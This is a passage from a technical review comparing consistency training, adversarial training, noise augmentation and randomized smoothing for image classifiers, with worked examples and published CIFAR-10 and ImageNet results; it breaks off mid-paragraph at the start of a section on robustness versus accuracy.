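- **Mostly correct pseudo-labels.** Fewer than a third of them are wrong in any class.
- **Expansion.** Take any group of images within a class that is no larger than the biggest share of wrong pseudo-labels in any class. The group's neighbourhood must be more than three times its size, or cover the whole class.

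A classifier that best balances fitting the pseudo-labels against consistency then has an error of at most

2/(c − 1) × (error of the pseudo-labels) + 2c/(c − 1) × μ

where c is the expansion factor, or one divided by the largest share of wrong pseudo-labels in a class, whichever is smaller. If 10% of the pseudo-labels are wrong in every class, the expansion factor is 6 and μ is 0.5%, the new classifier's error is at most 5.2%. If c were only 3, the first fraction would equal 1 and the theorem would promise no improvement.

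Consistency training can correct a first classifier's errors when its correct labels outnumber its wrong ones among neighbouring inputs. Suppose there are 100 unlabelled photographs of cats, 70 taken indoors and 30 in snow. The first classifier assigns each a pseudo-label, wrongly labelling 20 of the snow photographs "dog" and the other 80 photographs "cat". If the augmentations make all 100 photographs neighbours, a fully consistent classifier must give them all the same label. "Dog" would contradict 80 pseudo-labels and "cat" only 20, so training to fit the pseudo-labels favours "cat" and corrects all 20 errors.

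If the augmentations never connect the snow photographs with the indoor ones, the 20 wrongly labelled photographs have a neighbourhood of only 30, 1.5 times their number, so the expansion assumption fails. Labelling all 30 "dog" contradicts 10 pseudo-labels, while labelling them all "cat" contradicts 20. The consistent label with the fewest contradictions is therefore "dog", and the error spreads to the 10 snow photographs that the first classifier had right.

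It is hard to tell how often real data looks like the first case, because checking expansion requires the whole distribution of possible images, not just a training set. Wei and colleagues therefore tested it on images from a generative network. The theorem's consistency term is also stricter than those in UDA and FixMatch. It counts an image as inconsistent if any allowed change alters the predicted label, whereas those methods sample changes at random.

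In practice, FixMatch does spread some wrong labels, an effect known as confirmation bias. With 250 CIFAR-10 labels and a threshold of 0.95, 3.5% of the pseudo-labels it accepted at the end of training were wrong, and its test error was 4.8%. With a threshold of 0.25, both figures were 6.4%. The choice of labelled images can matter much more. When Sohn and colleagues trained with one labelled image per class, median accuracy was 78% with the most typical images, but accuracy was 10% with outliers, no better than guessing among ten classes.

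### Few-label results, and what has happened since

Sohn and colleagues reran the main methods with the same code and network. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-10, with error rates converted.

| Method | 40 labels | 250 labels | 4,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only, strong augmentation | 36.0% | 60.9% | 87.3% |
| Π-model | not tested | 45.7% | 86.0% |
| Mean Teacher | not tested | 67.7% | 90.8% |
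| UDA | 71.0% | 91.2% | 95.1% |
| FixMatch, with RandAugment | 86.2% | 94.9% | 95.7% |

With 250 labels, the Π-model, which uses a consistency term with weak changes, did worse than training on strongly augmented labelled images alone, even though it also used unlabelled images. UDA and FixMatch, which combined a consistency term with strong augmentation, did far better than either. The exact figures depend on the implementation, since Xie and colleagues' own paper reported 94.6% for UDA with 250 labels.

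Consistency training also improved results on larger images and on text. On ImageNet with 10% of the labels, UDA raised accuracy from 58.8% to 68.8%, and FixMatch reached 71.5%. On IMDb, a set of film reviews, UDA with 20 labelled examples had an error rate of 4.2%, lower than that of the best previous model, which had trained on 25,000.

Most of these image networks started from random weights. Classifiers today more often start from a network already trained on millions of images, such as CLIP or DINOv2, and this has removed much of consistency training's advantage. In *Revisiting Semi-Supervised Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, Zhang, Mai and colleagues (2025) found CIFAR-10 too easy to be a useful test, because a simple classifier on top of an unchanged DINOv2 reached 91.7% accuracy with few labels. They chose six harder datasets, including satellite images and eye scans, and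 tuned every method without a labelled validation set.

With pre-trained networks, training a small number of added weights on the labelled images alone often matched the semi-supervised methods. Zhang and colleagues tried two pre-trained networks with two ways of adding weights, and FixMatch had lower average accuracy than label-only training in all four combinations. With DINOv2 and one of these ways, FixMatch averaged 47.6% and label-only training averaged 56.0%. The results varied by dataset, though. On satellite images with two labels per class, FixMatch raised CLIP's accuracy from 72.1% to 77.4%, and SoftMatch, a later variant with a gradual threshold, raised it to 83.7%.

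Unlabelled images still helped when the pseudo-labels were better. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned several pre-trained networks, combined their votes on each unlabelled image, and trained a final network on the results without a confidence threshold. The final network's average accuracy ranged from 60.5% to 61.5% in the four combinations, against 51.6% to 56.0% for label-only training. Pseudo-labels from a single network gave little or no gain on average, so most of the improvement seems to come from combining networks. *Triple Expert Learning from Noisy Labels for Semi-Supervised Vision Foundation Model Adaptation* (2026) continued work on this problem.

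## Do the two methods pursue the same objective?

One template covers most of the methods described so far:

loss = L₀(f(x), y) + λ × D(f(x), f(x + d))

The symbols are the same as in the consistency loss, and d is the change to the image. Consistency training averages the second term over random values of d, while an adversarial version takes the term's maximum over all d in a perturbation set.

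Standard adversarial training does not have quite the same objective as consistency training, because it compares the model's output on the changed image with the label. A variant called virtual adversarial training (VAT), from *Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2017), compares it with the model's own output on the clean image instead. *Learning with Multiplicative Perturbations* (Yang and Ji, 2019) writes both methods with the same formula and changes only this target. TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019), was designed for robustness and also combines a worst-case search with the model's own output as the target.

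| | Target: the true label | Target: another output of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Random change | Data augmentation | Stability training, Π-model, Mean Teacher, UDA, FixMatch, AugMix |
| Worst-case change | Standard adversarial training | VAT, TRADES |

The two targets are closer than the table suggests. With cross-entropy, the adversarial loss splits exactly into two parts:

−ln p_y(x + d) = −ln p_y(x) + ln( p_y(x) / p_y(x + d) )

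Here p_y is the probability of the true class. The first part is the ordinary loss on the clean image, and d does not affect it. The second part measures how far the change lowers the true class's probability, so it serves the same purpose as D but uses only one class. If the probability of "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, this part is 0.41, while the KL divergence between the two outputs is 0.23. If it falls from 0.99 to 0.6, the values are 0.50 and 0.46. The two measures are nearly equal when a damaging change is made to an image that the classifier had classified correctly with high confidence.

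### What each version penalises when changes are small

For very small changes, a short calculation shows how the average and the maximum differ. Let p_k be the probability of class k on the clean image, and Δ_k the amount that the change adds to it. Each term of the KL divergence is −p_k × ln(1 + Δ_k/p_k), or approximately −Δ_k + Δ_k²/(2p_k). The probabilities add up to one both before and after the change, so the Δ_k add up to zero and drop out. Half the sum of Δ_k²/p_k remains. Each Δ_k is roughly the gradient of p_k multiplied by d, which gives

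KL ≈ ½ dᵀFd, where F = Σ (∇p_k)(∇p_k)ᵀ / p_k

F is the Fisher information matrix of the output with respect to the input, with one row and one column per input value. The number dᵀFd measures how sensitive the output is to a change in direction d. Miyato and colleagues derive the same approximation and call the matrix a Hessian, the general name for a matrix of second derivatives.

Take random noise with mean zero and variance s² in each input value, independent of the others. The product of two different coordinates of d averages to zero, and the square of any one coordinate averages to s². Only the diagonal of F survives, so the average penalty is

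(s²/2) × tr(F)

where the trace, tr(F), is the sum of the diagonal entries. A worst-case change of ℓ2 length e instead points in the direction of greatest sensitivity, the top eigenvector of F. Its penalty is

(e²/2) × λ_max(F)

where λ_max, the largest eigenvalue, is the sensitivity in that direction. The trace is also the sum of all the eigenvalues. Noise therefore penalises sensitivity added up over every direction, and the worst-case search penalises it in one.

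With three classes, F has at most two positive eigenvalues. Suppose the two largest are 10 and 0 at one image, and 5 and 5 at another. Noise gives both images the same penalty, but the worst-case penalty is twice as large at the first image, where all the sensitivity is in one direction.

With two classes, F has a single non-zero eigenvalue, so the trace and the largest eigenvalue are equal. For the three-pixel cat classifier, with weights (2, −3, 1) and a "cat" probability of 0.55, that eigenvalue is 0.55 × 0.45 × (4 + 9 + 1), or about 3.47. For a change of length 0.1, the worst-case penalty is 0.0173 by the formula, and the exact KL divergence is 0.0174. Random noise of the same typical length gives a third of that penalty on average, because it spreads over three directions. The fraction is far smaller for a real image with thousands of input values.

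With ten classes, the trace can be at most nine times the largest eigenvalue, so driving either one to zero drives the other to zero too. In this limit, the two methods define a perfectly smooth classifier the same way, but they differ in which imperfections they remove first and how strongly they penalize them.

### Noise, gradients and curvature

The trace penalty is older than consistency training. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, studied networks that learn from noisy inputs paired with their true labels. Tikhonov regularisation adds a penalty on the size of a function's derivatives to the loss. For squared error and small noise of variance η², Bishop showed that training with noise is equivalent to training without it and adding

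(η²/2) × Σ (∂y_k/∂x_i)²

averaged over the data, with one term for each output y_k and input value x_i.

For cross-entropy with a separate yes-or-no output for each class, Bishop's formula divides each squared slope by y_k(1 − y_k). This is the trace of the Fisher matrix, though Bishop does not mention the matrix. Each output has probabilities y_k and 1 − y_k, with equal and opposite slopes, so the trace adds the squared slope divided by y_k to the squared slope divided by 1 − y_k. The sum is the squared slope divided by y_k(1 − y_k).

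The full expansion of the noise augmentation loss contains terms with the gap between output and label, but Bishop shows that they cancel at the best-fitting function, where the output for each input equals the average label for that input. The remaining penalty therefore contains no labels. If the noise is small, the dataset is large and the network is flexible enough to reach that function, noise augmentation and consistency training with noise have the same minimum, to leading order. In the stability training experiments, noise augmentation made the network underfit and the consistency loss did not, which suggests that the noise people use in practice can be too large for this equivalence to hold.

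For worst-case changes, the label matters even in the limit. A change of ℓ2 length e can raise the loss by about e times the length of the loss gradient, so to first order, standard adversarial training is a gradient penalty. Luo and colleagues group gradient penalties with other ways to keep the Lipschitz constant small. The KL divergence has no first-order term. In the three-pixel example, the change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.19, more than ten times the KL divergence. The divergence is so much smaller because its terms for the fall in "cat" and the rise in "not cat" almost cancel at 55% confidence. On such uncertain images, adversarial training with labels therefore penalizes small changes much more than the KL divergence does.

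The loss also has a second-order term, ½ dᵀHd, where H describes its curvature around the image. By the chain rule, H is F plus a term for the bending of the logits:

H = F + Σ (f_k − y_k) ∇²z_k

Here f_k is the probability of class k, y_k is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and z_k is the logit. In a network whose logits are locally linear, H equals F, so penalising the largest curvature of the loss is equivalent to penalising the worst-case KL divergence for small changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues justified their curvature penalty theoretically by using such a local quadratic approximation to relate low curvature to robustness. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) proposes penalising an upper bound on the whole network's curvature, which also limits curvature away from the training images.

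### Virtual adversarial training

Miyato and colleagues wanted to train on worst-case changes when most images have no label. They search for the change that most alters the model's current output, which stands in for the missing label. This is why they call the method "virtual" adversarial training.

FGSM cannot find this change because the divergence is at its minimum, zero, at the clean image, so its gradient there is also zero. VAT instead uses power iteration, a standard method that finds a top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a random vector by the matrix and rescaling it. Suppose F has eigenvalues 9 and 1, and the random start is (0.6, 0.8), measured along the two eigenvectors. Multiplying gives (5.4, 0.8), and rescaling to length 1 gives (0.99, 0.15). This one round raises dᵀFd from 3.9 to 8.8, close to its maximum of 9.

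For a CIFAR-10 image, with 3,072 input values, F would have more than nine million entries. VAT avoids computing them by moving the image a millionth of a unit in the random direction and taking the gradient of the divergence there, which is approximately proportional to the product it needs. It then scales this gradient to length ε, adds it to the image, and trains the network to bring the output on the changed image closer to the clean output, which it holds fixed. With one round, this takes at most three times as much computation as ordinary training. More rounds did not reduce the error on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, which was 14.18% with one round and 14.25% with four.

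In the same paper, Miyato and colleagues tested the loss with random directions, which isolates the effect of the search. With 100 labelled digits, the error on clean test images was 6.81% with random directions and 1.36% with VAT. On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels and a smaller network, the errors were 18.56% and 14.87%. On digits, even with its best weight, 7, and nine random directions averaged per update, the random version did worse than VAT with a weight of 1. This result agrees with the eigenvalue analysis, although the changes had an ℓ2 length of 2, probably too large for the small-change formulas.

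Replacing the true label with the model's own prediction as the target made less difference. With all 60,000 labels, ℓ2 adversarial training against the true label had an error rate of 0.71% on digits, and VAT, which uses the model's prediction, had 0.64%.

### TRADES

Zhang, Xing and colleagues began with an exact split of the error under attack:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of clean images that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that are close enough to the decision boundary for an allowed change to flip the answer. If a classifier mislabels 10 of 100 images and an attack can flip 30 of the other 90, the natural error is 10%, the boundary error is 30%, and the robust error is their sum, 40%.

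Reducing one of these errors can increase the other. In the paper's toy example, inputs run from 0 to 1 and the correct label switches every time the input rises by ε. A classifier that follows every switch makes no natural errors, but an attacker who can change the input by up to ε can flip all its answers. A classifier that always gives the same answer has natural and robust errors of 50% each.

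TRADES gives each error its own term in the loss. The ordinary loss on the clean image stands for the natural error, and a worst-case consistency loss stands for the boundary error:

L₀(f(x), y) + β × max over x′ of D(f(x), f(x′))

Both terms are substitutes for error counts, which have no useful gradient. For two classes, Zhang, Xing and colleagues prove that a loss of this type leads to an upper bound on the robust error, and that no tighter bound of this form holds for every distribution and classifier. They call the version for many classes a heuristic. It searches with PGD, which usually maximizes the KL divergence. As in VAT, the gradient of this divergence is zero at the original image, so the search starts from a copy with a tiny amount of random noise added.

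The weight β (1/λ in the paper) sets the balance between the errors. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased accuracy under 20-step PGD from 26.5% to 50.6% and lowered clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. With a larger network and β at 6, TRADES reached 56.6% under attack. The network from Mądry and colleagues scored 47.0%, and stability training, which has the same kind of loss but uses random noise, scored 0.15%.

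TRADES had a smaller lead over standard adversarial training in a later comparison. In *Alleviating Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training With Consistency Regularization*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2022) retrained both methods on the same smaller network and took the best checkpoint of each. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 49.6% for TRADES and 47.0% for standard adversarial training. Some of the original gap may have come from the weaker attack used to measure it and from robust overfitting in the older network.

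### Adding a consistency loss to adversarial training

Robust overfitting gave researchers a practical reason to combine the two methods. In *Consistency Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, Tack, Yu and colleagues (2021) make two augmented copies of each image and attack each copy separately, using the true label. They train the network to classify both attacked copies correctly and add a Jensen–Shannon term that penalizes differences between its two outputs.

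At the end of training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 44.9% for standard adversarial training and 56.4% for the full method. Most of this gain came from AutoAugment, a set of strong augmentations, which raised accuracy to 55.2% without the consistency loss. Adding the loss raised it another 1.2 points. Early stopping also recovers much of the gain. Under AutoAttack, the full method led by 8.1 points at the end of training, but by only 1.4 points when Tack and colleagues compared each method's best checkpoint.

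Compared with AutoAugment alone, adding a consistency loss between two copies that had not been attacked, as in AugMix, raised clean accuracy from 85.4% to 88.0% but lowered accuracy under attack from 55.2% to 53.1%. If adversarial and consistency training had the same objective, adding this loss should not have lowered accuracy under attack.

Zhang, Gao and colleagues nevertheless argue that the goals match, since both methods train a model to give the same output on an image and a changed copy. They combine Mean Teacher with adversarial training, so that the student learns to match its output on the attacked image to the averaged teacher's output on the clean one. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 47.0% to 50.8%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 83.6%. The gap between robust accuracy on training and test images, a measure of robust overfitting, shrank from 42.1 to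 17.4 points.

The clean accuracy of 83.6% came from switching the consistency loss on at epoch 100, when overfitting usually starts. With the loss on from the first epoch, clean accuracy was 79.5%. The gap was about as small without the averaged weights, so the consistency loss seems to account for most of the reduction. On a larger network, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

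The two papers are compatible. Zhang, Gao and colleagues always include an attacked image in the comparison, so their term is much like the one in TRADES. The term that hurt robustness in the tests by Tack and colleagues compared two random augmentations and did not address the worst case. Their baseline also already used strong augmentation, so it had less overfitting left to reduce.

### What the template leaves out

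A consistency term ignores the label even when it uses worst-case changes, as in TRADES. If a classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout the perturbation set, TRADES can correct it only through the ordinary loss on the clean image, whereas standard adversarial training trains the classifier to give the correct label on the changed images.

The published TRADES algorithm lets gradients flow through the outputs for both the clean and perturbed images, as the Π-model does, so training can shrink the divergence by reducing the network's confidence on the clean image. VAT avoids this by holding the clean output fixed.

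The formulas with F describe a classifier only very close to an image, and a classifier can be flat there but steep a little further away. For example, multiplying the one-pixel classifier's score by 2,000 gives 2,000 × (x − 0.5). At a brightness of 0.51 the score is 20, the classifier is almost certain of "light", and F is only 0.008. For a shift of −0.02, the small-change formula predicts a KL divergence of less than 0.000002. The true value is about 20, because the classifier becomes almost certain of "dark". A penalty on F would barely change this classifier, but a search over the whole perturbation set could find the shift that flips its answer. VAT's best results on CIFAR-10 also came from perturbations far outside the small-change limit, which produced images that Miyato and colleagues describe as "on the verge of total corruption".

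The template also allows perturbation sets other than a ball or cube around the image. Yang and Ji search for a mask that blacks out the pixels that matter most to the output, and blacking out a pixel can change its value by far more than 8/255.

The noise formula doesn't apply to augmentations like those in UDA and AugMix either, because they do not change pixels independently. A slight change in brightness moves every pixel by the same amount, so it tests the classifier in only one direction. In the three-pixel example, the weights 2, −3 and 1 add up to zero, so making all three pixels brighter by 0.1 leaves the score unchanged. Consistency training on brightness changes would not change this classifier, although FGSM flips its answer by moving the same pixels by 0.1 each.

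## Does training on random perturbations protect against worst-case ones?

Training on random noise gives almost no protection against an attack that can change each pixel by as much as the noise does. A linear classifier like the one in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument shows why. Suppose it has 3,072 inputs, as many as a CIFAR-10 image, and each input has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves every input by 8/255 in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96. If a coin toss picks each direction instead, most of the moves cancel, and the change in score averages zero with a standard deviation of 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017. The worst-case change is √3,072, or about 55, times that standard deviation.

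Suppose a correctly classified image has a score of 0.5. The attack lowers the score to −0.46, which flips the label. Random signs would need a change of 29 standard deviations to flip the label, which in practice never happens. Training on the random changes also has almost nothing to correct, because they raise the logistic loss on this image by an average of 0.00004, compared with 0.48 for the attack.

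A similar limit applies to deep networks when input changes are small. With K classes, the trace of the sensitivity matrix F is at most K − 1 times its largest eigenvalue. For an image with d input values, the average penalty from noise is therefore at most (K − 1)/d times the penalty from a worst-case change of equal ℓ2 length. For CIFAR-10, this limit is 9/3,072, or about 0.3%. The noise must be at least 18 times as long as the worst-case change to give the same penalty.

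### Noise of the same size as the attack

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods on 229 networks and seven datasets. Its main example is a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. Ordinary training gave 94.85% accuracy on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack. Adding uniform random noise to the training data gave 94.17% on clean images and still 0% under AutoAttack. PGD training raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 46.34% but lowered clean accuracy to 83.83%. Five transformers showed the same pattern, with 0% under AutoAttack after uniform-noise training and 38% to 43% after PGD training.

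Replacing the noisy copies' labels with a consistency loss does not seem to protect against worst-case perturbations either, since stability training, which does this, also had close to zero accuracy under attack in the TRADES experiments.

Picking the worst of several random draws did not help much either. One method in PRBench draws 20 random changes per image and trains on those with the highest losses. Its accuracy was 33.45% under 20-step PGD but 0% under a stronger attack based on Carlini and Wagner's work. In the linear example, the attack lowers the score by 0.96, while the most damaging of 20 random sign patterns lowers it by only about 0.03 on average.

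### Is adversarial training also better against random noise?

A classifier that withstands every change within a limit also withstands random changes within that limit. Zhang, Wang and colleagues report that adversarial training also makes classifiers robust to random noise, and generally does so better than methods designed for that purpose. They suggest there may be little practical need for separate methods for random noise.

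Their noise score favours adversarial training, however, because it counts only images that the network classifies correctly without noise. For each of these, they draw 100 noisy copies and measure the share that keep the right label. They exclude the other images because one that is misclassified both with and without noise is not robust in any useful sense. But this means the score ignores the 16% of clean images that the PGD-trained network gets wrong. Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test cases in which the network is right both with and without noise. The table also lists these products for uniform test noise, calculated here from the published CIFAR-10 figures.

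| Training | Clean accuracy | Noise score, radius 0.03 | Score × clean accuracy | Noise score, radius 0.12 | Score × clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 47.07% | 44.6% |
| Uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 70.48% | 66.4% |
| Gaussian noise | 93.32% | 99.41% | 92.8% | 85.32% | 79.6% |
| PGD | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 94.85% | 79.5% |

At a radius of 0.03 (the training limit, rounded down), PGD training has the highest noise score but the lowest product, 9 points below that of ordinary training. At 0.12, about four times the limit, it matches Gaussian-noise training.

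The result at large radii depends on the test noise and the version of adversarial training. With Gaussian test noise at 0.12, the products are 76.7% for PGD training and 65.8% for Gaussian-noise training. With uniform noise at 0.12, the product is 82.9% for a variant that uses the KL divergence to search for changes, as TRADES does, but trains on the true label. The claim is therefore fairly well supported for noise much larger than the training limit, but for noise within that limit, adversarial training causes more errors than it prevents.

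### Do noise errors and adversarial examples have one cause?

The training noise in PRBench was small. Uniform noise within 8/255 has a typical ℓ2 length of about 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 image, while an attack that changes every pixel by the full 8/255 has a length of 1.74. By the estimate above, noise would need to be many times longer than the attack to have a comparable effect.

In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues trained on much larger noise, with a standard deviation of up to 0.4 per input value, which gives a noise vector of length about 22. This moderately improved robustness to worst-case changes. They argue that errors in noise and adversarial examples are both signs that the decision boundary is too close to the image.

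Their argument starts with a linear boundary. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value of an image. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, however many inputs there are. If a share μ of the noisy copies cross the boundary, its distance from the clean image must be

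distance = −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the distance is 0.23. With three inputs, a typical noisy copy is 0.17 from the original. With 3,072 inputs, it is 5.54 away, so the nearest error is more than 20 times closer than the typical noisy copy. The adversarial example looks surprisingly close only because people compare its distance with the length of the noise.

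Neural networks have curved decision boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked whether the formula still holds for them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the results from their CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks were close to the linear prediction.

They also give an argument that does not assume a linear boundary. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that if a share μ of noisy copies are errors, and μ is below one half, then at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ × Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error. This holds for any classifier, and a linear boundary achieves the maximum distance. The networks they tested were already close to that maximum, so training has to reduce the error rate in noise to move errors further from the typical noisy image. At σ = 0.1, raising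 the distance from 0.23 to 0.5 means cutting the error rate from 1% to about 3 in 10 million.

Noise training falls well short of such rates. A CIFAR-10 network trained with noise of σ = 0.15 classified 99.9% of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images. Ford and colleagues compare this gap with the similar one in adversarial training.

Because of this connection, accuracy in Gaussian noise can help check whether a defence works. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had only made the gradient useless to attackers, and none of them improved accuracy in noise. A defence that had moved the decision boundary farther from the inputs would probably have improved it.

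Several results show that a classifier can make few errors on noisy copies of an image and still have an error close to the clean image. The inequality applies to the noisy copies and doesn't directly constrain the clean image at their centre. A thin region of errors can reach close to that image while containing almost none of the noisy copies. For one photograph of a panda, the classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.08 "miniature poodle", a rate that implies a "miniature poodle" error at a distance of 0.246. PGD found one at 0.189, but a search for any wrong label found a different error at 0.024, about ten times closer than predicted.

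Training with Gaussian noise did more to raise the noise level that a network could tolerate, while adversarial training did more to increase the distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the linear prediction, and its errors were farther away than expected from its error rate under noise.

The clearest exception is the adversarially trained digit classifier from Mądry and colleagues. Under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Ford and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the classifier had learned to apply a threshold to the pixels. If the threshold is 0.5, a black pixel at 0 stays black after any change of up to 0.3, the limit used in training. Gaussian noise has no such limit, and at σ = 0.3 it would push about 5% of black pixels past the threshold.

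*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) gives evidence on both sides. The study used a controlled visual task with a known decision boundary. With training that approximated unlimited data, ordinary test errors were mostly near that boundary, on images that people also found hard. Adversarial errors appeared almost everywhere and were often obvious mistakes, so they were not just ordinary test errors found by a better search. But when the attacker could use only images that the task could produce, adversarial errors fell by 90%. Training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect, and the remaining errors looked like ordinary mistakes on difficult images. This supports Ford and colleagues' view that noise training can remove many adversarial errors, at least on a task where data is plentiful.

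### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gets a robustness guarantee from noise training by changing how the classifier predicts. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, run any "base" classifier on them, and take the label it gives most often. Few of the noisy copies fall in a thin region of errors next to the image, so that region hardly changes the vote.

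If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up gets p_B, the answer cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) × ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of noisy copies get the label "cat" and 10% get "dog". Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64.

The proof finds which base classifier, among all those that label 90% of the copies "cat", is most easily fooled by a given change. That classifier has a flat boundary at right angles to the change, as in Ford and colleagues' linear case. Moving the image by a distance r lowers its "cat" share to Φ(1.28 − r/0.5), which is 75% for a move of 0.3 and 50% for a move of 0.64. Every other base classifier with the same starting share keeps at least as large a "cat" share after the same move. This means Φ⁻¹ of the "cat" share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ,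 even if the base network is very steep.

Nobody can compute the vote shares of a neural network exactly, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them. They use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and 100,000 more to find a lower bound on its share. The certificate then has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong. In the example, the sampling error shrinks the radius only from 0.64 to about 0.63, but larger radii require many more copies. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of no more than about 3.8σ. Certification took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image. Predicting an ImageNet image's class without certifying it took 0.15 seconds with 100 copies.

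The guarantee holds for any base classifier but is useful only if that classifier can label noisy images correctly, so Cohen and colleagues train it on images with the same Gaussian noise. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the voting classifier labeled 67% of images correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. Their best result at a radius of 3.0 was 12%, using σ = 1.0, which gave 44% accuracy without an attack. A change of length 1.0 can move 1,000 of an ImageNet image's roughly 150,000 pixel values by 8 steps each.

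### A consistency loss for the vote

The certified radius depends on how often the base classifier gives the same label to noisy copies, which a consistency loss can increase directly. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add one to the usual noise training:

L = average over noise of [ L₀(f(x + d), y) + λ × L₀(f(x + d), m) ]

Here d is Gaussian noise, L₀ is the cross-entropy and m is the average of the network's outputs over noisy copies of x. Two copies per image are enough in practice, and the method needs no search for a worst-case perturbation.

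Cross-entropy with the average is also lower when the predictions are confident. If the classifier gives both copies 0.5 for "cat" and 0.5 for "dog", their KL divergence from the average is zero, but the cross-entropy is 0.69. If it gives both 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the KL divergence is still zero, but the cross-entropy falls to 0.33. Jeong and Shin found that with a large λ, a KL or squared-difference loss often made the class probabilities too close to equal.

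The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results with σ = 0.5. Each accuracy column shows the share of test images that the voting classifier labels correctly with at least the stated certified radius. The last column is the average certified radius over all test images, with wrong answers counted as zero. SmoothAdv is a form of adversarial training whose attacks target an approximation of the voting classifier.

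| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 65.7% | 22.0% | 3.9% | 0.525 |
| Stability training | 60.6% | 23.9% | 5.0% | 0.521 |
| Gaussian noise with consistency loss, λ = 20 | 59.0% | 37.8% | 21.0% | 0.737 |
| SmoothAdv, best settings | 53.1% | 37.2% | 24.0% | 0.717 |

Jeong and Shin's consistency loss raised the average radius by 40% and slightly beat SmoothAdv, with 8.7 hours of training instead of 23.1. Stability training did not help on average. It pulls noisy outputs towards the clean one, so the network also has to do well on clean images, which the vote never uses. The consistency loss compares noisy copies only with each other.

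Adversarial training kept an advantage at larger noise. With σ = 1.0, the best SmoothAdv network had an average radius of 0.785, compared with 0.742 for the consistency loss alone and 0.799 for the two combined. SmoothAdv was also slightly ahead on ImageNet at both noise levels tested.

Nandi, Addepalli and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds*, obtained similar gains when they repeated training with the consistency loss. With σ = 0.25, the average radius was 0.429 for Gaussian training alone and 0.545 with the consistency loss added. They also found that the noise used for voting need not match the training noise. Voting with σ = 0.30 raised the average radius with the consistency loss to 0.584 and lowered clean accuracy from 74.4% to 72.8%.

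PRBench's uniform-noise network scored 0% under attacks within an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. This limit defines a cube around each CIFAR-10 image whose corners are 1.74 from the image, so a certified radius of 1.75 covers the whole cube. The voting classifier with the consistency loss is therefore provably right on at least 21.0% of test images under any attack within 8/255, apart from the small chance of a sampling error. PGD training scored 46.34% under AutoAttack in PRBench, but that is an upper bound on robust accuracy, while 21.0% is a lower bound. The voting classifier was trained with noise whose typical length is about 28, or 16 times the distance to a corner, and it classifies only 59.0% of unattacked images correctly.

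## What do they do to accuracy on ordinary test data?

Adversarial training usually lowers clean accuracy, while consistency training usually does so only if the input changes it uses are very large. The size of the drop from adversarial training depends on the data. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues got 93.8% clean accuracy from ordinary training and 83.5% from adversarial training. On handwritten digits, the larger of their two networks scored 99.51% after ordinary training, 99.48% after adversarial training and 99.59% with TRADES.

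The loss of accuracy surprised many researchers, who had thought of adversarial training as the best possible data augmentation. It trains on the altered copies of each image that most confuse the classifier, and they expected those copies to be the most useful.

### Features that an attacker can reverse

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that the most accurate classifier and the most robust one can rely on different features. In the paper's example, the label is +1 or −1, and one strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Many weak features are each drawn at random from a distribution whose mean is only slightly on the label's side of zero.

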